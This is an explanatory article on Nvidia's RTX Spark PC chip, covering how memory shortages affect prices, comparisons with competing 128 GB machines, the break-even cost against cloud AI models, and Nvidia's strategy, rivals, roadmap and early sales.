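Computers, phones and servers mostly use DRAM as their working memory, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the great majority of it. The GPUs in AI data centres need a stacked, very fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. A gigabyte of HBM uses considerably more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A factory that switches to HBM therefore produces less memory in total, and new factories take years to build.

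RTX Spark is exposed to this in two ways. It needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop to do what Nvidia advertises, and it uses LPDDR5X, the type found in expensive phones and alongside Nvidia's Grace processors in data centres. Nvidia's largest customers are therefore competing with its PC buyers for the same memory.

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, Android Authority reported on December 3. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027, and the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026. If IDC is right, RTX Spark machines probably won't get much cheaper in the next few months, though makers with unsold stock may still discount particular models.

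The DGX Spark shows how quickly the shortage has raised prices. Nvidia launched it in October 2025 at $3,999 with 128 GB of memory. A year later, the company introduced a version with the same chip and half the memory. It starts at $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the original launch price, according to *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026). Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, describes Nvidia as struggling to keep the machine anywhere near its original price.

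The Surface Laptop Ultra gives the clearest view of what a PC maker charges for memory, because two of its versions have the same chip and the same 1 TB of storage. The one with 128 GB costs $2,200 more than the one with 32 GB:

**$2,200 ÷ 96 GB = about $23 per gigabyte**

If Microsoft charged the same amount for each extra gigabyte, going from 32 to 64 GB would add about $730, and a 64 GB Surface would cost roughly $4,430. This is only an estimate, because PC makers often don't price memory evenly. It suggests that a laptop with enough memory to run agents comfortably costs much closer to $4,500 than to the advertised $2,600.

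That $23 per gigabyte probably includes a healthy margin for Microsoft on its larger versions, on top of the cost of the chips. GMKtec, a Chinese maker of small desktops, sells a complete AMD machine with 128 GB of memory for $3,499.99. At Microsoft's rate, the memory alone would account for about $2,930 of that, leaving about $570 for the processor, the storage drive, the case and GMKtec's profit, which is implausibly little.

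Buyers should choose the amount of memory carefully because the LPDDR5X chips are soldered to the circuit board and they can't add more later. Microsoft advertises the Surface's storage as upgradeable, so someone with a limited budget can take the small drive and spend the savings on memory.

### The same 128 GB in other machines

Voltgrid News compared desktops with 128 GB of unified memory. The table adds the Surface laptop at its October price:

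| Machine | Chip | Storage | US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 1 TB | $3,499.99 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 2 TB | $4,799 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Nvidia N1X | 1 TB | $5,899.99 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 | Nvidia GB10 | 1 TB | $5,999 (out of stock) |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Nvidia N1X | 2 TB | $5,999.99 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | Nvidia N1X | 2 TB | $7,590 |
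| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | Nvidia GB10 | 2 TB | $7,901 |

With a 2 TB drive, the GMKtec costs $3,649.99, which is slightly less than a Surface laptop with only 32 GB of memory and $2,350 less than Microsoft's desktop with the same memory and storage. Its AMD chip generates short replies about as fast as Nvidia's and runs ordinary Windows programs without translation. The extra $2,350 for Microsoft's desktop mostly buys CUDA and better speed with long documents. That is hard to justify for someone who just wants to chat with a large local model, but it may be worth it to a developer whose tools require CUDA, since hours lost to making them work on AMD hardware also cost money.

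Dell's RTX Spark and GB10 machines are unusually easy to compare because they have the same memory and storage capacity. The GB10 version costs $311 more, which buys Nvidia's Linux system and the fast network connection, but most people who want a Windows PC have no use for either.

Apple's prices are harder to compare. In *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra startet mit RTX Spark zum hohen Preis*, Brecher compares the entry Surface, at a converted price of about €2,320, with an M5 Pro MacBook Pro that sells for about €2,450 on Amazon in Germany. The converted price leaves out German VAT. With 19% added, the Surface would cost about €2,760, some €300 more than the MacBook. Brecher doesn't give the MacBook's memory, so the comparison doesn't show which company charges more for the same amount of memory.

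Microsoft advertises large advantages over the MacBook that might justify a higher price. It claims up to 5.1 times as many frames a second in Unreal Engine 5, a program for building games and 3D scenes, as an M5 Pro MacBook with the same 64 GB of memory. According to the footnote, the RTX Spark PCs used upscaling and fourfold frame generation, while the MacBook rendered every frame itself. Counting only rendered frames, the advantage falls to about 1.3 times, and upscaling made those frames easier to render. The claim of up to 5.4 times faster AI video generation is more useful because both machines produced 121-frame clips with the same 22-billion-parameter model. Microsoft paid for both tests, so independent results would carry more weight.

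A laptop with a separate graphics card can't match these machines' memory, because even the best laptop cards have only 24 GB of their own, but it competes well at the same price. GamesRadar+ says $2,599.99 is about average for a gaming laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti, which is a faster class of card than the RTX 5070 that Nvidia compares RTX Spark to. The RTX 5070 Ti's 12 GB of memory is too little for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but so is the memory in a 24 GB RTX Spark laptop. The gaming laptop should be faster with smaller models that fit on both. The entry-level RTX Spark laptop is thinner and lighter than most gaming laptops, but it lacks the large memory that is the main reason to buy the chip for AI.

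### Is it cheaper than paying for a cloud model?

The makers promote RTX Spark partly as a way to save money. ASUS (2026) writes that owning the hardware turns "variable pay-per-use cloud spending into predictable computing capacity". According to Ballerstatus' *ASUS ProArt RTX Spark* (2026), the company also claims that a heavy user's cloud bills could exceed the price of the PC within five to ten months.

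The claim is easy to test with a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth limits the N1X to about 22 tokens a second with such a model. If the machine kept that up day and night, it would write:

**22 tokens × 86,400 seconds = about 1.9 million tokens a day**

Many companies host open models and charge by the million tokens. Their prices vary and change often, so this example assumes a round $1 per million. At that price, a day's output would be worth $1.90, or $694 a year. If the PC averaged 100 W and electricity cost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power would cost 41 cents a day, or $149 a year. The owner would save $545 a year, enough to recover the price of the $3,699.99 Surface in almost seven years and that of the $5,999.99 desktop in 11.

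A more general way to do the sum is to ask how expensive the hosted model must be for the PC to break even. The table assumes that the machine lasts three years and is worth nothing afterwards, with the same power use and electricity price:

| Use | Tokens a day | Break-even price per million, $3,700 laptop | Break-even price per million, $6,000 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tokens a second, all day | 1.9 million | $1.99 | $3.10 |
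| 13.1 tokens a second, all day | 1.13 million | $3.35 | $5.20 |
| 40 tokens a second in total, all day | 3.46 million | $1.10 | $1.70 |
| 22 tokens a second, two hours a day | 0.16 million | $21.55 | $34.81 |

The second and third rows use the speeds StorageReview measured on an ASUS desktop, with one request and with eight at once. A 32 GB laptop may not have enough memory for eight long requests, so its $1.10 figure is an optimistic estimate.

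Utilisation matters more than anything else in the table. Even at two hours of use a day, which produces a lot of text for one person to read, the PC would break even only against a very expensive model. A hosting company's servers handle many customers' requests at once, which spreads the hardware cost over far more tokens.

Cloud services also charge for the text a model reads, which the calculation leaves out. Including this charge favours the PC, because agents read much more than they write. ASUS assumes 15 tokens of input for each token of output, with 70% of the input already in the service's cache and therefore cheaper. If new input costs a fifth as much as output, and cached input a tenth as much as new input, the 15 input tokens cost slightly more than the one output token, and the whole cloud bill is about 2.1 times the output charge alone. That would lower the break-even output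 price in the first row from $1.99 to about 95 cents. The PC has to read the text too, but with good caching that takes little time compared with writing.

Even so, ASUS's payback estimate of five to ten months looks optimistic. It assumes a $6,000 ProArt P16 with 128 GB, which would have to replace $600 to $1,200 of cloud spending a month to pay for itself in that time. With ASUS's mix of input and output and the same assumed discounts, a PC generating 1.9 million output tokens a day would replace that much spending only if the cloud model charged roughly $5 to $10 per million output tokens.

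ASUS gets its result by using Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices rather than the price of a hosted copy of the same open model. The comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise pay for one of those companies' models and finds the local one just as good for the job. For everyone else, it treats the PC as a replacement for a better product. A customer who is satisfied with an open model can also rent that model, usually for much less than Anthropic or OpenAI charges. ASUS acknowledges that cloud services "remain valuable for frontier-scale models and burst capacity".

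Most home users don't pay for AI by the token. At $20 a month, a chatbot subscription would take more than 15 years to cost as much as the $3,699.99 Surface. For someone who asks a few questions a day, buying an RTX Spark machine to save money will cost much more than it saves.

The people most likely to recover the cost will use the machine heavily, such as a developer whose agents test code overnight or a studio that generates hundreds of images a day. They also need work that a mid-sized open model can do well. Walker describes a compromise using Switchyard, an Nvidia tool now included in Hermes Agent. It sends everyday tasks to the local model and harder ones to the cloud, which should cut the bill without giving up the better model entirely.

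The calculation also changes for someone who would have bought the laptop anyway, perhaps for video editing. Their only extra cost for running a model is electricity, about 21 cents per million tokens at 22 tokens a second, so local AI saves money whenever the hosted model costs more than that. But if they chose 128 GB instead of 32 GB only to run larger models, the savings still have to cover the $2,200 difference in price.

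## Why is Nvidia selling a PC chip, and who are its rivals?

RTX Spark won't add much to Nvidia's revenue soon, because everything the company sells outside data centres brings in only about 7% of the total. The chip is more valuable for keeping AI developers on Nvidia's software and giving the company a part in AI agents that run on people's own computers. Its closest rivals are Apple and AMD, which already sell chips with a large GPU and shared memory. Qualcomm and Intel compete with it in Windows laptops, although Intel is also an Nvidia partner.

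### The first attempt

In 2012, Microsoft released the Surface RT, a tablet with Nvidia's Tegra 3 chip and a version of Windows for Arm processors. ServeTheHome calls this effort "ultimately a flop". Its operating system, Windows RT, looked like ordinary Windows but had no translator like Prism, so it couldn't run programs written for Intel and AMD processors. Owners had Microsoft Office and whatever was in Microsoft's new store, which lacked many popular apps. In July 2013, Microsoft took a $900 million charge over its Surface RT inventory. Nvidia supplied the chip for one more Surface tablet and then dropped out of Windows on Arm.

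Software was the main weakness, but it is now much better. ServeTheHome lists Chrome, Firefox, Photoshop and VLC among the programs with Arm versions. Prism has also gained support for AVX and AVX2, x86 instructions that process several numbers at once and that some games and creative programs need in order to start.

Nvidia's return took several years. Reuters reported in October 2023 that the company was designing an Arm processor for Windows PCs that could go on sale as early as 2025, after Qualcomm's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended. In January 2025, Nvidia announced the GB10, developed with MediaTek, and promised a small desktop using the chip for that May. The desktop, later named DGX Spark, came out in October. By then, press reports had moved the Windows version to 2026. The display fault that heise online described and the work of adapting Windows probably each explain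 part of the delay. But the Windows chip was late only relative to press reports, since Nvidia hadn't announced a date for it before June 2026.

MediaTek is likely to remain involved. Nvidia said in its November results it had deepened their partnership in "local computing" as well as in data centres and cars (reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026).

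### What Nvidia gains

Most thin laptops don't have a separate graphics chip, so Nvidia earned nothing from them before RTX Spark. Apple and AMD have also shown that one chip can hold a GPU large enough for serious work, which could reduce demand for Nvidia's laptop graphics chips. With its own complete chip, Nvidia can sell to makers of thin laptops and protect itself if that demand falls.

CUDA is probably the stronger reason. A developer can write an AI program on an RTX Spark laptop, test it with a small model, and then run largely the same code on rented Nvidia GPUs in a data centre. On a Mac, they would use Apple's tools and have to adapt the program before moving it to Nvidia servers. Developers who start on CUDA are therefore more likely to need Nvidia's much more expensive hardware later. Nvidia promoted this to investors in August, describing RTX Spark as having the "full CUDA"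 ecosystem.

The laptop doesn't match an AI server exactly. Most AI servers run Linux, and the fastest code for Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell GPUs uses instructions that its smaller Blackwell chips lack. A developer who needs to tune a program for those servers still has to finish the work on a server.

Nvidia probably isn't interested in the PC market for its own sake, according to Ranjit Atwal of the research firm Gartner (quoted in Channel Dive, 2026). Atwal expects agents to spread from the cloud to companies' own servers and then to personal devices, and thinks Nvidia wants to provide the platform that manages them in all three places. OpenShell fits this explanation well, since Nvidia offers it for both PCs and data centres.

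Microsoft has its own reasons for backing the chip. According to TechRepublic, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June that the aim was "unmetered intelligence" in every home and on every desk, meaning AI that users don't pay for by the token. Microsoft also gets a second supplier of Arm processors for Windows.

### How small is the PC business?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The rest falls into a category called Edge Computing, which Nvidia defines as including PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. The table combines its recent results with Nvidia's recalculated figures for earlier quarters:

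| Quarter ended | Data centre | Edge Computing | Edge share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Edge Computing revenue grew by about 42% in a year, but its share of Nvidia's total fell because data-centre sales more than doubled. In the latest quarter alone, data-centre revenue rose by $18.6 billion, more than twice Edge Computing's entire revenue. Blackwood (2026) concludes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that demand for AI infrastructure now largely determines Nvidia's financial performance.

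PCs are only part of Edge, the smaller category. In the October 2025 quarter, when Nvidia still reported gaming separately, gaming brought in $4.3 billion, about 75% of the recalculated Edge figure. The gaming figure itself included chips for game consoles.

Even strong sales of RTX Spark might add little to Nvidia's revenue. Selling a million chips in a quarter would be a very good result for a new line of expensive PCs. If Nvidia received $1,000 for each chip, an amount chosen only for illustration, those sales would bring in $1 billion, less than 1% of its latest quarterly revenue.

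### IDC's argument

In June, Tom Mainelli of the market research firm IDC described RTX Spark as a single bet that a meaningful share of future AI work belongs on the PC instead of in a data centre.

Microsoft's previous attempt to use AI features to sell PCs disappointed. Its Copilot+ PCs relied on the NPU, but few developers wrote programs for it, and the PCs launched with fewer headline features than promised. Mainelli found it telling that in June Nvidia and Microsoft barely mentioned the NPU or Copilot+ and talked about the GPU and agents instead.

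IDC thinks cost is the main argument for local AI, because it expects paying cloud prices for every token to become unsustainable once agents work all day. Moving some of that work to a PC the customer already owns would allow wider use of agents. This is plausible for heavy users, but not for people who would never save enough on cloud fees to cover the price of the PC.

In the short term, the plan depends on open-weight models. Mainelli wrote that these might already be good enough to run useful agents on a machine like RTX Spark, and that they would make the plan credible for a year or two. But the best models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which run them in data centres and sell access. IDC argues that local AI can succeed in the long run only if these companies offer subscriptions that use the customer's PC for simple jobs and the cloud for hard ones. None had done so by June.

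They have good reasons to hesitate. A company that puts its model on customers' PCs makes the model easier to copy and loses some of the revenue from running it. It would also have to make a smaller version, since the largest models don't fit in 128 GB. Perplexity's Portable Computer and Nvidia's Switchyard are the nearest things to IDC's proposal. Both can divide work between a local open model and a cloud model, though the customer still pays the cloud company's usual price.

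Nvidia is also trying to make sure good open models keep appearing. It develops its own, called Nemotron, and adapts its software for others, including DeepSeek and Qwen. In its November results, it listed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where many people download open models. These efforts could keep RTX Spark useful for longer than IDC's year or two, even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI change nothing, but IDC expects open models to always trail the best commercial ones.

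IDC's other condition is that corporate IT departments trust agents on employees' PCs. IDC considers the controls in Windows and OpenShell a sensible but unproven answer to those departments' concerns.

### Why most people may stay with the cloud

A cloud model works on an old laptop or a phone, needs no setup, and improves whenever its developer releases a new version. It is usually more capable than a local model, and cheaper for light use. Privacy is a reason to choose a local model, but millions of people already keep their email and photos on other companies' servers.

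IDC doesn't expect RTX Spark to bring AI agents to the mainstream either. It thinks the people willing to pay for a fully equipped machine will mostly be developers and creative professionals who already know how they would use a local model.

According to Channel Dive, The Futurum Group expects the AI PC market to grow by an average of 38% a year and reach $350 billion by 2030, helped by companies replacing old computers from 2027. But most computers sold as AI PCs are ordinary laptops with an NPU, so the forecast is weak evidence of demand for a $4,000 machine that runs large models. Channel Dive also reports that business adoption of AI PCs had begun to slow in late 2025, and IDC now expects total PC shipments to fall in both 2026 and 2027.

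If people keep using the cloud for AI, Nvidia loses little, because data centres buy most of their AI chips from it. According to Nvidia's August results, even Apple uses Nvidia GPUs in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. PC makers have more at risk, since they design, stock and sell the machines.

### Does it help or harm competition?

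IDC welcomes Nvidia as a fourth serious maker of Windows processors and thinks its arrival will push Intel, AMD and Qualcomm to improve. This argument is strongest for Arm laptops, where Qualcomm was previously Windows buyers' only choice.

Nvidia's control of so many parts of the same machine is a worry. The maker of an ordinary gaming laptop can combine an Nvidia GPU with an Intel or AMD processor and negotiate with each supplier. A maker that uses RTX Spark has to take Nvidia's processor and GPU together, and many of the AI programs that justify the price need CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia hardware. If the purchase of Hugging Face goes ahead, Nvidia will also own a major source of AI models. Customers who build years of work around these products will find it hard to switch to another supplier.

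In June, ServeTheHome raised a related concern that Nvidia might be dictating designs to PC makers, as it had with the GB10 desktops, because the laptops on stage looked so alike. The site described those desktops as clones of the DGX Spark. The finished laptops have eased that concern somewhat because they differ in screen size, cooling and battery, and one of Lenovo's folds into a tablet. The desktops also differ widely in price, although they all contain the same chip.

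Apple has even more control over its computers, because it designs the chip, the operating system and the machine. But Apple doesn't supply chips to other PC makers, so they don't depend on it in the same way. Nvidia's use of open-source software limits the problem a little, because someone who runs a model in llama.cpp can move the same file to a Mac or an AMD PC.

### Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Intel

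The rival chips on sale this autumn show where each company is already strong. They can't have been responses to the June announcement, because a processor takes years to design.

ServeTheHome considers Apple the leader among makers of single-chip designs with large GPUs. Apple's Max chips have faster cores and faster memory than the N1X, and its laptops last longer on a charge. The chips' main disadvantage for AI developers is that they don't support CUDA. Buyers also have to use macOS, which rules out Apple's chips for many businesses and most people who play PC games.

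AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips are the closest equivalent in Windows PCs. According to ServeTheHome, PC makers have used them mostly in small desktops for AI, which left Nvidia with few direct competitors among Windows laptops. HP's ZBook Ultra G1a is one exception. AMD's chips run ordinary Windows programs without translation, and the newest ones support more memory than the N1X.

Qualcomm is no longer the only supplier of Arm chips for Windows 11, but Nvidia's arrival may also help it. Games and programs that developers convert to Arm for RTX Spark can also run on Snapdragon laptops, unless they depend on Nvidia's GPU. Qualcomm's latest chip has much less powerful graphics than the N1X but faster individual cores, which suits people who want a light laptop for office work.

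Intel is both a partner of Nvidia and a possible rival. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to make x86 PC chips that include Nvidia's RTX graphics. Such a chip could offer many of RTX Spark's advantages without needing Prism, so it might compete directly with Nvidia's own chip, though Nvidia would still earn money from the graphics.

### A cheaper chip, then successors in 2028 and 2030

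Nvidia's roadmap from June includes a smaller RTX Spark chip, presumably the N1, rated at 400 trillion FP4 operations a second. Assuming that the figure includes sparsity and that the chip runs at the same 2.54 GHz as the N1X, the size of its GPU follows from the earlier formula:

**400 trillion ÷ (8,192 × 2.54 billion) = about 19 blocks**

Nvidia would probably use 20 blocks at a slightly lower speed, giving the chip 2,560 CUDA cores, half as many as the 18-core N1X. If the memory bus is also half as wide, as HotHardware expected, the chip would generate text about half as fast, reaching at most about 11 tokens a second with a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The smaller chip therefore makes most sense for people who want a cheaper Nvidia laptop and would run only small models.

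The next generation, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin design, is due in 2028 with LPDDR6 memory, and Rosa Feynman should follow in 2030. Each will have a large and a small version. Faster memory would help with the N1X's main weakness in AI, which is how fast it generates text, but the roadmap doesn't include a bandwidth figure.

ServeTheHome says these PC chips come about a year after Nvidia's large chips of the same generation. The gap looks closer to two years for Vera Rubin, because Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin data-centre systems in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

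Nvidia announced on November 12 that Jensen Huang, who presented this plan, had resigned. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, is now also interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026) concluded in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia can keep operating well without Huang but has yet to show who will set its direction. Kress has said the company's roadmap is "on track". The data-centre business would be safe under almost any successor, but a new leader could more easily drop a small PC business if its chips sold poorly.

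### How well is it selling?

Nvidia's revenue categories don't show how many RTX Spark chips it has sold, and there is no reliable figure yet for sales to customers. The October quarter ended only nine days after the first laptops went on sale, but PC makers need chips well before a launch, so Nvidia may have counted the first large orders in that quarter. Those orders could account for some of the quarter's $1 billion increase in Edge Computing revenue, but so could graphics cards, consoles or cars.

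The most encouraging evidence before the launch came from ASUS. *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand* (Hunt, 2026) reported in August that shops were ordering more laptops than ASUS could make. The company said that the "market response has far exceeded our expectations". But nobody had reviewed the laptops yet, and shops could still misjudge how many customers would pay the final price. Memory was also so scarce that a shortage might mean ASUS could build only a few laptops.

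In late November, some ProArt P14 models were discounted for Black Friday and Microsoft's desktop was in stock, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage of either. PC makers seem to be planning more than a brief experiment. They have named nine laptops so far, and TechRepublic cites a CNBC report of more than 30 laptops and 10 desktops over time.
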